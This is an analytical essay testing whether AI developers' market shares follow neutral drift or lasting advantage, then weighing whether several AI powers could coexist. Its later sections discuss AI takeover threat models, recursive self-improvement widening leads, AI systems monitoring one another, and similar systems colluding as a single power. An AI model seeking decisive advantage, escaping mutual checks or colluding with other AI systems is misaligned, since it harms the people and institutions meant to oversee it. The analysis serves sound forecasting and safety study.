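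OpenRouter's records show signs of lasting differences between developers. Borri and colleagues tracked accounts from their first use of a developer's models and found that 12.8 per cent of Anthropic's were still active in the twelfth week, compared with 6.4 per cent of Meta's. These accounts arrived over two years, so a single good release is unlikely to explain the gap. But Anthropic also had the fewest new accounts of the five developers studied, about 0.5 million, while DeepSeek had the most, 2.1 million. Even at Meta's retention rate, DeepSeek would have kept about twice as many accounts as Anthropic, so better retention alone is not enough to put a lineage ahead in active accounts.

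Between January 2024 and April 2026, OpenRouter customers spread their tokens over more model developers, while their spending moved towards a few expensive ones. Borri and colleagues' figures, converted into an effective number of lineages, rise from 6.6 to 9.0 when share is measured in tokens but fall from 5.0 to 2.9 when it is measured in dollars. Shared shocks alone could have concentrated spending this much, as could a lasting advantage in the work customers pay most for. OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and its customers are mostly software developers, so spending elsewhere may have moved differently.

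## Testing neutrality against data on use

Drift, a lasting advantage and shared shocks can each leave a market with a few large lineages and many small ones. But they change shares at different speeds and in different ways, so a good test has to follow shares over time and, if possible, individual customers. Ecologists spent several years fitting neutral models to single counts of trees and corals before they widely accepted the need for data over time.

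### Why a snapshot of shares is weak evidence

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that in September 2026 Anthropic received 55 per cent of companies' spending on APIs, through which their software sends requests to a model, while OpenAI received 31 per cent and Google 9. These shares resemble those in a neutral urn of 100 balls with a θ of 1, where the three largest lineages average 63, 21 and 9 per cent. They are equally consistent with Anthropic having the best models and still displacing the others. Nobody has measured θ for this market, so an analyst would have to choose the value that best matched the shares, and a good match would then be weak evidence of neutrality.

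Gotelli and McGill (2006), in *Null versus neutral models*, identify the same weakness in ecological tests. A null model shuffles or samples real data to find the pattern expected if some mechanism were absent, so its constraints come directly from the data. A neutral model needs rates of speciation and migration, which ecologists can almost never measure. They usually fit these rates to the same data they use to test the model, which makes the test too lenient. When Robert Ricklefs estimated the size of the metacommunity of tropical American trees directly and combined it with Hubbell's θ, the model predicted that an average species would die out after only nine generations.

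Geneticists get around this problem by studying changes in DNA that do not alter the protein a gene produces, because the rate of these changes shows roughly how fast neutral evolution proceeds. Gotelli and McGill note that ecology has no equivalent. AI might have one, though nobody appears to have used it. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model. If they charge the same price and are equally reliable, changes in their market shares would show how much customers' choices vary when the model is the same.

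In *A test of the unified neutral theory of biodiversity*, McGill (2003) asked whether the neutral model fits better than a simpler description, usually the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of species' abundances form a bell curve. He concluded that it did not for the trees on Barro Colorado. Hubbell and colleagues reanalysed the same trees in *Neutral theory and relative species abundance in ecology* (2003) and found that their model fitted better than the lognormal and had fewer adjustable numbers. Gotelli and McGill reviewed such comparisons in 2006 and found that the neutral model often fitted worse than the lognormal and sometimes better, but rarely significantly better.

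Neutral theory's predictions about several communities at once are harder to match to data by adjusting a parameter. Dornelas, Connolly and Hughes compared coral communities across the Indian and Pacific Oceans in *Coral reef diversity refutes the neutral theory of biodiversity* (2006). The communities differed from one another far more than the neutral model predicts, and their patterns of common and rare species did not match it either. Gotelli and McGill describe a similar failure to predict how strongly some species tend to occur at different sites from one another. A neutral model with short-distance dispersal produces about 0.5 standard deviations more of this separation than chance, but the average in 96 published data sets was 2.67.

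Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) report in *A niche for neutrality* that all sides by then agreed that models with and without niches can generate very similar abundance curves. They recommend measuring how fast species grow instead.

### Following individual trees

In *Non‐zero‐sum neutrality test for the tropical rain forest community*, Takeuchi, Ohtsuki and Innan (2022) built a test that uses two counts of a forest and what happened to each tree between them. They applied it to the Barro Colorado plot and an equal-sized one at Pasoh, Malaysia. Their Barro Colorado data cover about 21,000 trees, probably the larger ones, since the full count includes more than 235,000 stems.

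They estimated θ and the immigration rate from the earlier count and used these values to simulate neutral forests. Each simulation ran until as many trees had died as in the real forest, and they kept the simulations that ended with the same number of trees as the real one. In each of these, they counted the new species, meaning those found among the young trees but not among the survivors of the earlier count. They rejected neutrality if the number of new species in the real forest fell outside the range that contained 95 per cent of the simulations. The test did not depend on the zero-sum rule, because the total number of trees could change.

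| Forest and interval | Deaths | New trees | New species | Neutral range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barro Colorado, 2000–2005 | 2,474 | 2,173 | 3 | Up to 6 |
| Barro Colorado, 1990–2010 | 7,995 | 7,721 | 13 | 3–16 |
| Barro Colorado, 1982–2005 | 8,842 | 9,537 | 27 | 6–22 |
| Pasoh, 1990–1995 | 2,274 | 3,996 | 16 | 3–17 |
| Pasoh, 1985–2005 | 7,716 | 9,715 | 45 | 19–43 |

Over intervals of three to five years, the test rejected neutrality in one of eleven comparisons. Over twenty years or more, it rejected neutrality in every comparison at Pasoh and in some on Barro Colorado, always because the real forest had gained more species than a neutral one should. These rejections are unlikely to be false alarms. When Takeuchi and colleagues applied the test to communities they knew to be neutral, it wrongly rejected between 2 and 6 per cent of them, close to or below the intended 5 per cent.

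They also repeated the analysis using only the number of trees of each species at each count. For the same forests, this version rejected neutrality in only one case. Totals don't show deaths that are offset by births. Market shares have the same limitation, because a lineage that holds 30 per cent in two successive years may have kept all its customers or replaced most of them.

### Tests that can separate luck from advantage

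The most direct test is whether growth depends on an individual's lineage. Adler and colleagues propose plotting each species' growth per individual against its share of the community. In a neutral community, every species has the same flat line. If one species' line is higher than the others, that species has an advantage. If the lines slope downwards, species grow faster when they are rare, which protects them from exclusion.

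Adler and colleagues illustrate this with two annual plants. Suppose each plant of species A produces 8.1 seeds and each plant of species B produces 11.9. If each species suppresses the other as strongly as it suppresses itself, then by their formula a rare A population changes by a factor of 0.68 a year and disappears. If suppression between the species is only 55 per cent as strong, the factor is 1.16 and both persist. But if the seed numbers are 7.2 and 12.8, the same protection from weaker suppression gives a factor of 0.96, and A slowly dies out. Coexistence therefore depends on how this protection compares with B's advantage in seed production, and an analyst has to measure both.

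The way fluctuations vary with market share helps separate drift from shared shocks. Under drift, the variance of the change in a lineage's share p is proportional to p(1 − p), so a lineage with 10 per cent of the market should have about nine times the variance of one with 1 per cent. Shared shocks make the variance proportional to the square of p(1 − p), which raises the ratio to about 83.

Survey error can be mistaken for drift in this test because both produce variance proportional to p(1 − p). If two surveys each ask n randomly chosen customers, the difference between their results has a sampling variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. Drift over one renewal period has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/Jₑ. Two yearly surveys of 400 customers would make an unchanging market look like one with 400 effective choosers.

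Turnover among the leaders helps test neutrality because drift is slow in large markets. Suppose two lineages hold 40 and 27 per cent. With 1,000 effective choosers, it takes about 13 renewal periods for the typical movement from drift to be as large as the gap between them. With a million, it takes about 13,000. Frequent changes of leader in a market with many independent customers are therefore evidence against drift, though either shared shocks or changing advantages could cause them.

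A known change in price or quality allows a more controlled test. If a developer halves its price and its customers neither stay longer nor increase in number relative to its rivals', small price differences probably do not matter to customers. If its use rises sharply, customers do compare prices. The test works best when the timing of the change does not depend on demand. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) mentions one possible event to study, the temporary suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5, which ended by July 2026. Records of what each affected customer used before, during and after the suspension would show how many moved to a rival and how many came back.

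### Neutral models of language, culture and money

Researchers have applied neutral models to several things that people copy from one another. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) reviews the evidence from language. The best case is New Zealand English, which formed when settlers from different parts of Britain and Ireland mixed in the nineteenth century. Over two generations, most of the variation between their dialects disappeared.

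Gareth Baxter and colleagues tested whether each pronunciation's chance of becoming universal had equalled its initial share, using the linguist Peter Trudgill's estimates of how common the successful pronunciations had been at first. Two of these had started as minorities. The observed outcome was about a tenth as likely as the most probable one, but even less likely outcomes had a combined probability of 74 per cent, so Baxter and colleagues had no reason to reject neutrality.

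The speed of the change counted against drift. The dialect formed in about 50 years among about 100,000 or more speakers, and in the neutral version of Trudgill's theory the time required is proportional to the number of speakers. That time also depends on how long people remember what they hear, but even with a very short memory it was far longer than two generations. Blythe concludes that drift probably did not produce the dialect. Similarly, which AI lineages survive might be consistent with drift even if the speed of their rise is not.

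Blythe is more sceptical of other apparent successes. Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths found that a neutral model could reproduce how often English words occur and how quickly irregular verbs become regular. In both cases they fitted parameters to the data, and their model treats all words as competitors even when they have different meanings. Counting an image generator and a coding assistant as rivals for the same customer would be a similar mistake in a market study.

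Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, extended the approach to first names, decorations on prehistoric pottery and citations of patents. In each case a few variants were extremely common and most were rare, as a model of random copying with occasional inventions predicts. But the shape of a distribution, like any snapshot, is weak evidence of the process that produced it, and people might copy names at random yet judge patents on their merits.

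The closest precedent for AI is *Evolutionary dynamics of the cryptocurrency market* (2017), in which ElBahrawy and colleagues studied 1,469 digital currencies introduced between April 2013 and May 2017. Total market value grew greatly, but the number of active currencies, the distribution of market shares and the rate of turnover stayed fairly stable, and a neutral model reproduced the main patterns. Because the model matched turnover as well as market shares, this is stronger evidence for neutrality than a match to a single distribution. But market value is a poor measure of individual choices, because a change in a currency's price alters the value of every unit at once. A test of how variance changes with market share might have detected such shared shocks.

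### Enterprise spending as advantage and as drift

No published study appears to have applied such tests to the shares of AI developers. The longest series available comes from Menlo's surveys, whose sponsor has a stake in Anthropic. The figures up to 2025 are from Costa, and those in the last column are from Menlo's 2026 report.

| Share of enterprise spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | September 2026 |
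|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | – | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | – | 21% | 9% |

Costa filled in OpenAI's 2024 share by interpolation, so it has no value as evidence. All the calculations that follow are new.

If Anthropic's gain came from a steady advantage, s, we can estimate s from the change in its share relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's share was 0.24 times OpenAI's in 2023 and 1.48 times OpenAI's in 2025. The natural logarithm of this ratio rose by 1.82 in two years, so s would be about 0.9 a year. The ratio of spending on Anthropic's models to spending on OpenAI's would then have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

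To read the same change as drift, we need to know how far a share can wander by chance. The earlier formula for falling diversity also applies if we count only two groups, one lineage and all its rivals, so p(1 − p) shrinks on average by a factor of exp(−2t/Jₑ) over t renewal periods. The average share stays at p, so whatever p(1 − p) loses must appear as variance between possible outcomes:

variance = p(1 − p) × (1 − exp(−2t/Jₑ)).

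OpenAI started with a p of 0.5. If customers renew yearly, t is 2. With 74 effective choosers, the variance is 0.25 × (1 − exp(−4/74)), or 0.0132, and the standard deviation is 11.5 percentage points. OpenAI's fall of 23 points is then two standard deviations, which is unusual but possible. With 1,000 effective choosers, it would be seven standard deviations, which drift would practically never produce.

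Anthropic's rise from 12 to 40 per cent is harder to explain by drift. A small share normally fluctuates less, so drift would require fewer choosers to produce this rise. The next table gives the number of choosers at which each change equals two standard deviations.

| Renewal period | Jₑ for OpenAI's fall | Jₑ for Anthropic's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 147 | 39 |
| One year | 74 | 19 |
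| Seven years | 11 | 3 |

(The possible outcomes for a small share are lopsided, with a long tail of large gains, so a two-standard-deviation rise is somewhat more likely than the same fall from 50 per cent.)

Spending is concentrated, but probably not enough to leave so few independent choosers. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) takes its title figure from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. If that 1 per cent means 700 companies with equal budgets, Jₑ is about 1,100. Unequal budgets would lower it. Under the assumptions made earlier, the two customers that supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 would alone limit Jₑ to about 217.

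Correlated choices could further reduce Jₑ, the effective number of choosers. If every pair of choosers had a correlation of only 0.014, even an unlimited number of them would behave like about 74 independent ones. But customers' choices become correlated when they all react to a shared shock, such as a release or review. A low Jₑ fitted to market shares might therefore measure shared shocks rather than provide evidence for drift.

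Two endpoints cannot distinguish between these explanations because they provide only one observed change, and each explanation has an adjustable parameter that can fit it. The change of 1.82 in two years is consistent with an s of 0.9, with drift at a small enough Jₑ, or with shared shocks whose volatility σ is about 1.3 per square-root year, which would make a change of that size typical.

### What the 2026 figures add

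A third date makes it possible to check whether the advantage was steady. The table below shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between each pair of developers. The interval between the last two surveys is counted as a year, although it was closer to ten months.

| Pair | 2023–2025, per year | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic relative to OpenAI | +0.91 | +0.18 |
| Anthropic relative to Google | +0.05 | +1.17 |
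| OpenAI relative to Google | −0.86 | +0.99 |

With a constant advantage of 0.91, Anthropic's share would have reached about 3.7 times OpenAI's in 2026, but in Menlo's figures it was 1.8 times. Google gained on OpenAI quickly for two years and then lost ground even faster.

*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that the polling company Morning Consult interviewed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for the 2026 survey, between 8 and 26 September. The 2025 survey covered about 500. If every respondent counted equally, the standard error of Anthropic's gain on OpenAI in 2026 would be about 0.16, so the gain of 0.18 is hardly distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's recovery against Google would be more than four standard errors. The true errors are larger, because a few respondents with huge budgets can determine a share of spending, but this reversal is probably real, and a steady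 advantage cannot explain it.

Drift does not explain the whole period any better. With 74 effective choosers and yearly renewal, each developer's change in the last year is within two standard deviations of what drift predicts. But the chance that a lineage would rise by drift from 12 to at least 55 per cent in three renewals is less than one in a thousand. The chance is still well below 1 per cent after allowing for Anthropic having been picked because it rose most.

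The pattern is more regular when Anthropic is compared with all its rivals combined. The logarithm of the ratio between its share and theirs rose by 0.84, 0.75 and 0.61 in successive intervals, and the last rise is equivalent to about 0.73 a year if that interval was ten months. An advantage of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 a year would produce this pattern. Most plausibly, Anthropic had an advantage lasting several years while shocks moved its rivals up and down. If the pairs in the table had no lasting advantages, their movements would imply a σ of between 0.7 and 1.1, though an estimate from two intervals is very rough.

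Blythe's review suggests caution in interpreting smooth growth, because when researchers look back from a winner to its beginnings, its average path under drift is also S-shaped, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a slow finish. This applies to Anthropic, which attracts attention because it rose. Menlo, as reported in heise online's *Changing of the guard*, dates that rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and its acceleration to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Two well-received releases could be lucky shocks or signs of a better developer, and yearly figures cannot show whether shares moved when the models came out.

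The figures themselves are also open to doubt. Costa treats OpenAI's 50 per cent in 2023 as a share of spending, but Menlo Ventures described it in July 2025 as a share of usage. Menlo has also revised its estimates of total spending. Costa quotes $11.5 billion for 2024 and $37 billion for 2025, while the 2026 report gives $8.5 billion and $33 billion. If the method changed, that may explain some of the movement in shares.

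Another survey, by Wang and colleagues, put OpenAI's share of company spending at about 56 per cent in January 2026, roughly twice Menlo's figure for late 2025. If that is right, OpenAI may not have lost share since 2023. Costa attributes part of the difference to the surveys' definitions and samples, and notes that the rest favours the companies each publisher has invested in.

Growth also complicates the drift calculation. Menlo estimates that total enterprise spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, so at least 81 per cent of the 2026 total was new. Yearly renewal may therefore be the wrong unit of time, because decisions about new spending can matter more than decisions about old contracts.

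### The data that would decide

A decisive data set would record how much each independent buyer spent with each developer every month, over several renewal periods. It would also record who chose the model, when existing contracts ended, and what each model cost at the time. Researchers could then compare new customers' choices with existing shares, measure how variance changes with size, and check whether use shifted after a release.

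A test of neutrality needs data on many choices to detect a small advantage. Suppose that two model lineages have equal shares and one attracts 5 per cent more choosers than the other. It should win 51.2 per cent of the choices, and about 6,700 independent choices are needed before that differs from 50 per cent by two standard errors. For an advantage of 1 per cent, about 160,000 are needed.

Several organisations hold part of this information. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) presents Ramp's monthly index, which is based on payments instead of recollections. In June 2026, 42.4 per cent of the businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic and 39.5 per cent paid OpenAI. These percentages count a business once for each developer it pays, however little it spends. Among businesses that used platforms offering many models, 83 per cent paid both companies, so the overlap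 can be large. Sales through cloud providers make up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, but these purchases would probably appear under the provider's name.

Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models, publishes monthly shares of spending and tokens. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has had more than 60 per cent of spending there in every month since December 2025. In July 2026 it had 65.1 per cent of spending and 30 per cent of tokens, so its tokens cost on average about 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. The monthly figures are frequent enough to compare with release dates, but they do not show which customers moved, and people who choose a gateway probably switch more readily than most. OpenRouter's account records, which Borri and colleagues analysed, follow individual accounts but cover only a small part of AI use. The research firm YipitData tracks about 1,000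 medium-sized and large companies, but its panel is proprietary.

Nobody appears to publish full records for a representative group of buyers. Ramp's unpublished data may come closest. Freedom Bunker reports that 55.9 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's network paid for AI in September 2026, or about 39,000 if the network has 70,000 members. If each of them made one independent choice between two equally large lineages, the sample would be large enough to detect a 5 per cent advantage, but not a 1 per cent advantage.

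## How long several AI powers could last side by side

Chance and small advantages can both take decades to remove an AI lineage. This suggests a hopeful argument, that the world may have time to prepare for very powerful AI before any one system dominates. The argument has five premises:

1. The leading AI systems stay nearly equal.
2. Chance removes equal competitors slowly.
3. A small advantage also displaces competitors slowly.
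4. While several systems share the market, none has enough power to take over, and each restrains the others.
5. Institutions can adapt in the time this leaves them.

If all five are true, no single system takes over before institutions adapt. No one appears to have published the argument in this form, though several authors have defended or disputed parts of it.

Neutral theory supports only the second and third premises, and only under conditions that AI markets may not meet. Drift is slow if many people choose independently, and displacement is slow if the better lineage's advantage stays small. But large shocks from model releases can concentrate a market within a few years, even if no lineage has a lasting advantage. The other premises depend on evidence about AI research, governments and how AI systems fail.

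### One power or several

The hope is to postpone what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long historical trend from small bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. He also argued that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. Because "eventually" sets no date, his view is compatible with several AI powers lasting for a century first.

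His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more specific about timing, arguing that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before its rivals might have time to establish a singleton. It also warns that even if several superintelligent systems emerged together, a second technological leap could later give one of them a decisive advantage. An essay on competition with China, *the free world must prevail*, applies similar reasoning to states and predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage.

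In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. But without such changes, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional".

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro went further and proposed lasting balance as the goal. In a 2007 talk, which a participant in the same discussion transcribed, he described a large "ecology" of AI agents and humans under a shared constitution. He said humans would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. He added that people were only beginning to think about how to build such a society.

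Bostrom and Christiano disagree more about how likely a large lead is than about whether it would be decisive. The likelihood depends on how fast AI progresses. In September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks of progress apart, and Moonshot's was four to five months behind. Those gaps are small if AI takes ten years to go from useful to overwhelming. If it takes six months, a developer four months behind might never get the chance to respond. Benchmark scores alone therefore cannot establish that rivals are nearly equal in the sense the first premise requires.

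### A lead that feeds on itself

In the calculations for slow displacement, a lineage's advantage stayed the same as it gained share. But a larger lineage may earn more money for research, learn from more users or attract better staff. Suppose its relative growth rate, s, is k times its share minus that of its only rival. If k is 1 a year and the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, s starts at 0.2 a year and rises as the lead grows, so the ratio of their shares grows by about 29 per cent in the first year.

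Let x be the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that x is zero when the shares are equal. The difference in shares is then tanh(x/2), which is very close to x/2 when x is small. The lead therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = k × tanh(x/2) ≈ (k/2) × x.

A small lead grows exponentially at a rate of k/2 and doubles about every 1.4/k years. Exactly equal shares would stay equal, but any disturbance would start a lead that grew by itself. The next table shows what happens after one lineage reaches 51 per cent. In the last column, the lineage keeps its initial advantage but gains nothing from becoming larger.

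| k per year | From 51% to 90% | From 51% to 99% | From 51% to 99% if the advantage stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 years | 55 years | 1,140 years |
| 1 | 8.4 years | 11 years | 228 years |
| 5 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 46 years |

Self-reinforcement can therefore turn a difference too small to measure into dominance within about a decade. It also gives chance more influence, because a lucky release that moves a lineage from 50 to 51 per cent can decide which lineage wins, when it would normally matter little.

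The available spending data show no clear sign of this effect. If k were 1 a year, Anthropic's growth relative to all its rivals combined should have risen by about 0.6 a year as its share of enterprise spending went from 12 to 55 per cent. In Menlo's figures it fell slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.73 a year. OpenAI also lost share despite holding 50 per cent in 2023. But Menlo's series covers only three intervals, and a self-reinforcing lead might arise in a developer's research before it showed up in sales.

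### AI systems that speed up AI research

Developers already use their models to build the next ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and estimate the feedback's strength by multiplying three numbers.

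One number in the formula is the return to research, which measures how much algorithmic efficiency improves as research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency is high if a developer needs little computing power to train a model of a given capability. Efficiency and research effort both appear to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Another number measures how much capability rises with efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula. The remaining number is the effect of more capable models on research effort, which nobody has measured well.

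The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds one. For that to happen, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

One estimate of the actual effect comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Capability had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the real effect may be even weaker.

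They also expect it to grow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. In a separate note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors write that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration, though they describe their calibration as very loose.

Feedback can widen a lead even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Multiplying the three estimates gives a current feedback strength of about 0.56. Suppose two developers never copy each other and train their models with equal computing power, but one always has twice the other's researchers and experimental computing. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the better-resourced developer's lead would eventually settle at a level that depends on the strength of the feedback. The figures below are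 new calculations from that model, and the last column assumes progress of 14 ECI points a year.

| Strength of feedback | Leader's advantage in efficiency | Lead in ECI points | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4 months |
| 0.56 | 4.9 times | 10 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 23 | 19 months |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At its estimated current strength, feedback would more than double the lead that the extra resources bring. At the threshold of one, the lead would have no limit, but a lead could become dangerous well below that. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power during a self-sustaining acceleration.

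Several bottlenecks might prevent this. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit, so its contribution shrinks once the easy improvements are gone. Computing power for experiments may be another limit, since adding AI researchers achieves little if they have to wait for the same servers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, using data from four developers between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

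An acceleration could also stop partway. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. The first developer to do this would gain about 4.5 ECI points, or four months of progress. Its rivals could catch up by making the same improvement, so the spurt would disturb the balance but might not end it.

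The length of each improvement cycle also affects how long several AI powers could last side by side. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the cycles would have to shorten rapidly towards zero. But a lead can become decisive without infinite growth. If a one-point lead grew by half in every cycle, it would exceed 11 points after six cycles, which would take 18 months with three-month cycles and six months with one-month cycles. Many customers would not have reconsidered their supplier by then, so market shares could still look balanced.

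The feedback might also speed up all developers equally. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, all the major American developers have begun to automate large parts of their research. If they do so equally well, their order would stay the same but the gaps between them would widen, because a developer the same number of months behind would trail by more capability when progress is faster.

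### What pulls rivals together

Developers that fall behind can learn from those ahead by reading published research, hiring a rival's staff, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Each method becomes more useful as the leader pulls away, because there is more to copy.

Judging by open-weight models, followers seem able to keep up, though it is unclear from these models how much of this is due to copying. The best open-weight model was about five ECI points behind the frontier in July 2026, the same gap as in the previous September. If progress became three times as fast and followers still took as long to catch up, the gap would be about 15 points. Imitation would then keep rivals close only if they also learned to copy faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 forecasting study in which experts gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing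 power would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent.

Copying is harder when the leader keeps its best model to itself. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed to a chart of how much OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents. The median rose from about $150 a day in July to about $600 in late August. His best guess was that employees had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers benefited from the model for several weeks while it had no market share and outsiders had no outputs to learn from.

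Buyers also help rivals survive. Most of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed use or test at least three model families, and some governments insist on a domestic supplier. But a customer can keep a second supplier under contract while giving it very little work, so using several suppliers may preserve a lineage without making it equal to its rivals.

The balance between these forces can be put into the earlier equation. Suppose that imitation and cautious buyers reduce any lead at a rate of r per year, in proportion to its size:

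dx/dt = k × tanh(x/2) − r × x.

Equal shares are stable if r is greater than k/2. If r is smaller, a lead grows until the two forces cancel. With a k of 1 a year, the outcomes are:

| r per year | Where the shares settle |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.45 | 76% and 24% |
| 0.4 | 86% and 14% |
| 0.3 | 95% and 5% |
| 0 | One lineage takes everything |

Reducing r from 0.6 to 0.4 moves the market from equality to near-dominance by one lineage. Imitation and cautious buying can therefore sustain two lineages indefinitely in a large market, but a modest weakening of either could end their equality. There appears to be no published estimate of k or r for AI developers. Frequent changes of leader since 2024 suggest that leads at the frontier have not yet become self-reinforcing, although OpenAI held the top position for most of that period.

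Revenue may also do less to reinforce a developer's lead than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips and data, but that investors still fund most of developers' spending. A lineage with few customers can therefore keep competing as long as investors expect it to recover. Investors could also change their minds much faster than customers do, and cut off several small developers in the same month.

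### From use to power

Equal market shares would not guarantee equal power, which also depends on computing capacity, money, weapons and government support. Anthropic had the largest share of enterprise spending in Menlo's 2026 survey, yet it rents much of its computing capacity from Google, which develops a rival lineage.

The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed how large an advantage a company would need to overpower everyone else. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output. After a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

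Today's developers would start from a much higher level. A billion dollars would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach $10 trillion. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would have to grow about 300-fold to take in $10 trillion in a year. That is still an enormous increase, but economic size is a less reassuring obstacle than it was in 2014.

Another participant objected that controlling the main armies would be enough to dominate the world economy, even without holding half of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches AI forecasting, added in KatjaGrace's discussion that an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, in which an AI advises one side and ends up in charge, rather than a war between machines and people. He compared this to the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men relied heavily on local allies.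 An AI system with a small market share could gain power this way if it had the right clients.

Governments can also act against a leading AI developer. Christiano thought that a dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everybody else's. Such intervention could restore a balance of power, but it could also destroy one, because a government that took over the leading developer would combine the company's technology with its own army and police. States that feared falling behind might sabotage a rival's project through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres.

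Mergers and nationalisation can remove competitors in a day. If two of five equal lineages merge, the effective number of lineages falls from five to 3.6. If instead one government takes control of three and another takes the other two, it falls to 1.9, although customers may still see five products with the same shares as before.

A sudden event could end a balance between AI powers long before slow displacement does. With a steady advantage of 5 per cent a year, one of two equal lineages would need 92 years to reach 99 per cent of the market. If a merger, state seizure or decisive breakthrough had a 5 per cent chance of ending the balance in any given year, the balance would have an even chance of ending within 14 years and a 99 per cent chance of ending within 92. That annual risk is an invented figure, but even a much lower one would matter over such a long time. The time slow displacement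 takes is therefore an upper limit on how long a balance is likely to last.

A breakthrough would not always be decisive. For four years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. One member of the reading group thought it could have used them to dominate the world, but another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities. Rivals with inferior technology may therefore survive for years if the leading country cannot disable them at once or chooses not to.

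### Whether similar systems would check one another

Omohundro's proposal relies on AI systems catching one another's misconduct, which works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two systems misses one dangerous action in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action one time in a hundred. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5 times in a hundred, and if they always fail together, the second system adds no protection. Systems are likely to make correlated errors when their developers train on similar data, copy one another's methods and distil one another's models.

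Similar systems might also cooperate against everybody else. Bostrom noted that a singleton could form if all sufficiently advanced agents came to accept the same basic values, because the agents and their shared values would then count as a single agency. Several AI lineages could therefore have separate names, owners and customers and still act as one power on the most important questions.

Rivalry between their owners would provide some protection, because companies and governments with opposing interests have reason to expose a rival's failures. But they can only report what they detect, and they may prefer to hide a fault that their own system shares. Some could also agree to divide the market or resist regulation together.

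*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) gives limited evidence that differences between models are valuable. Hodel and West tested whether several different models could learn from one another and so slow the loss of knowledge that Gilestro studied in models trained on generated data.

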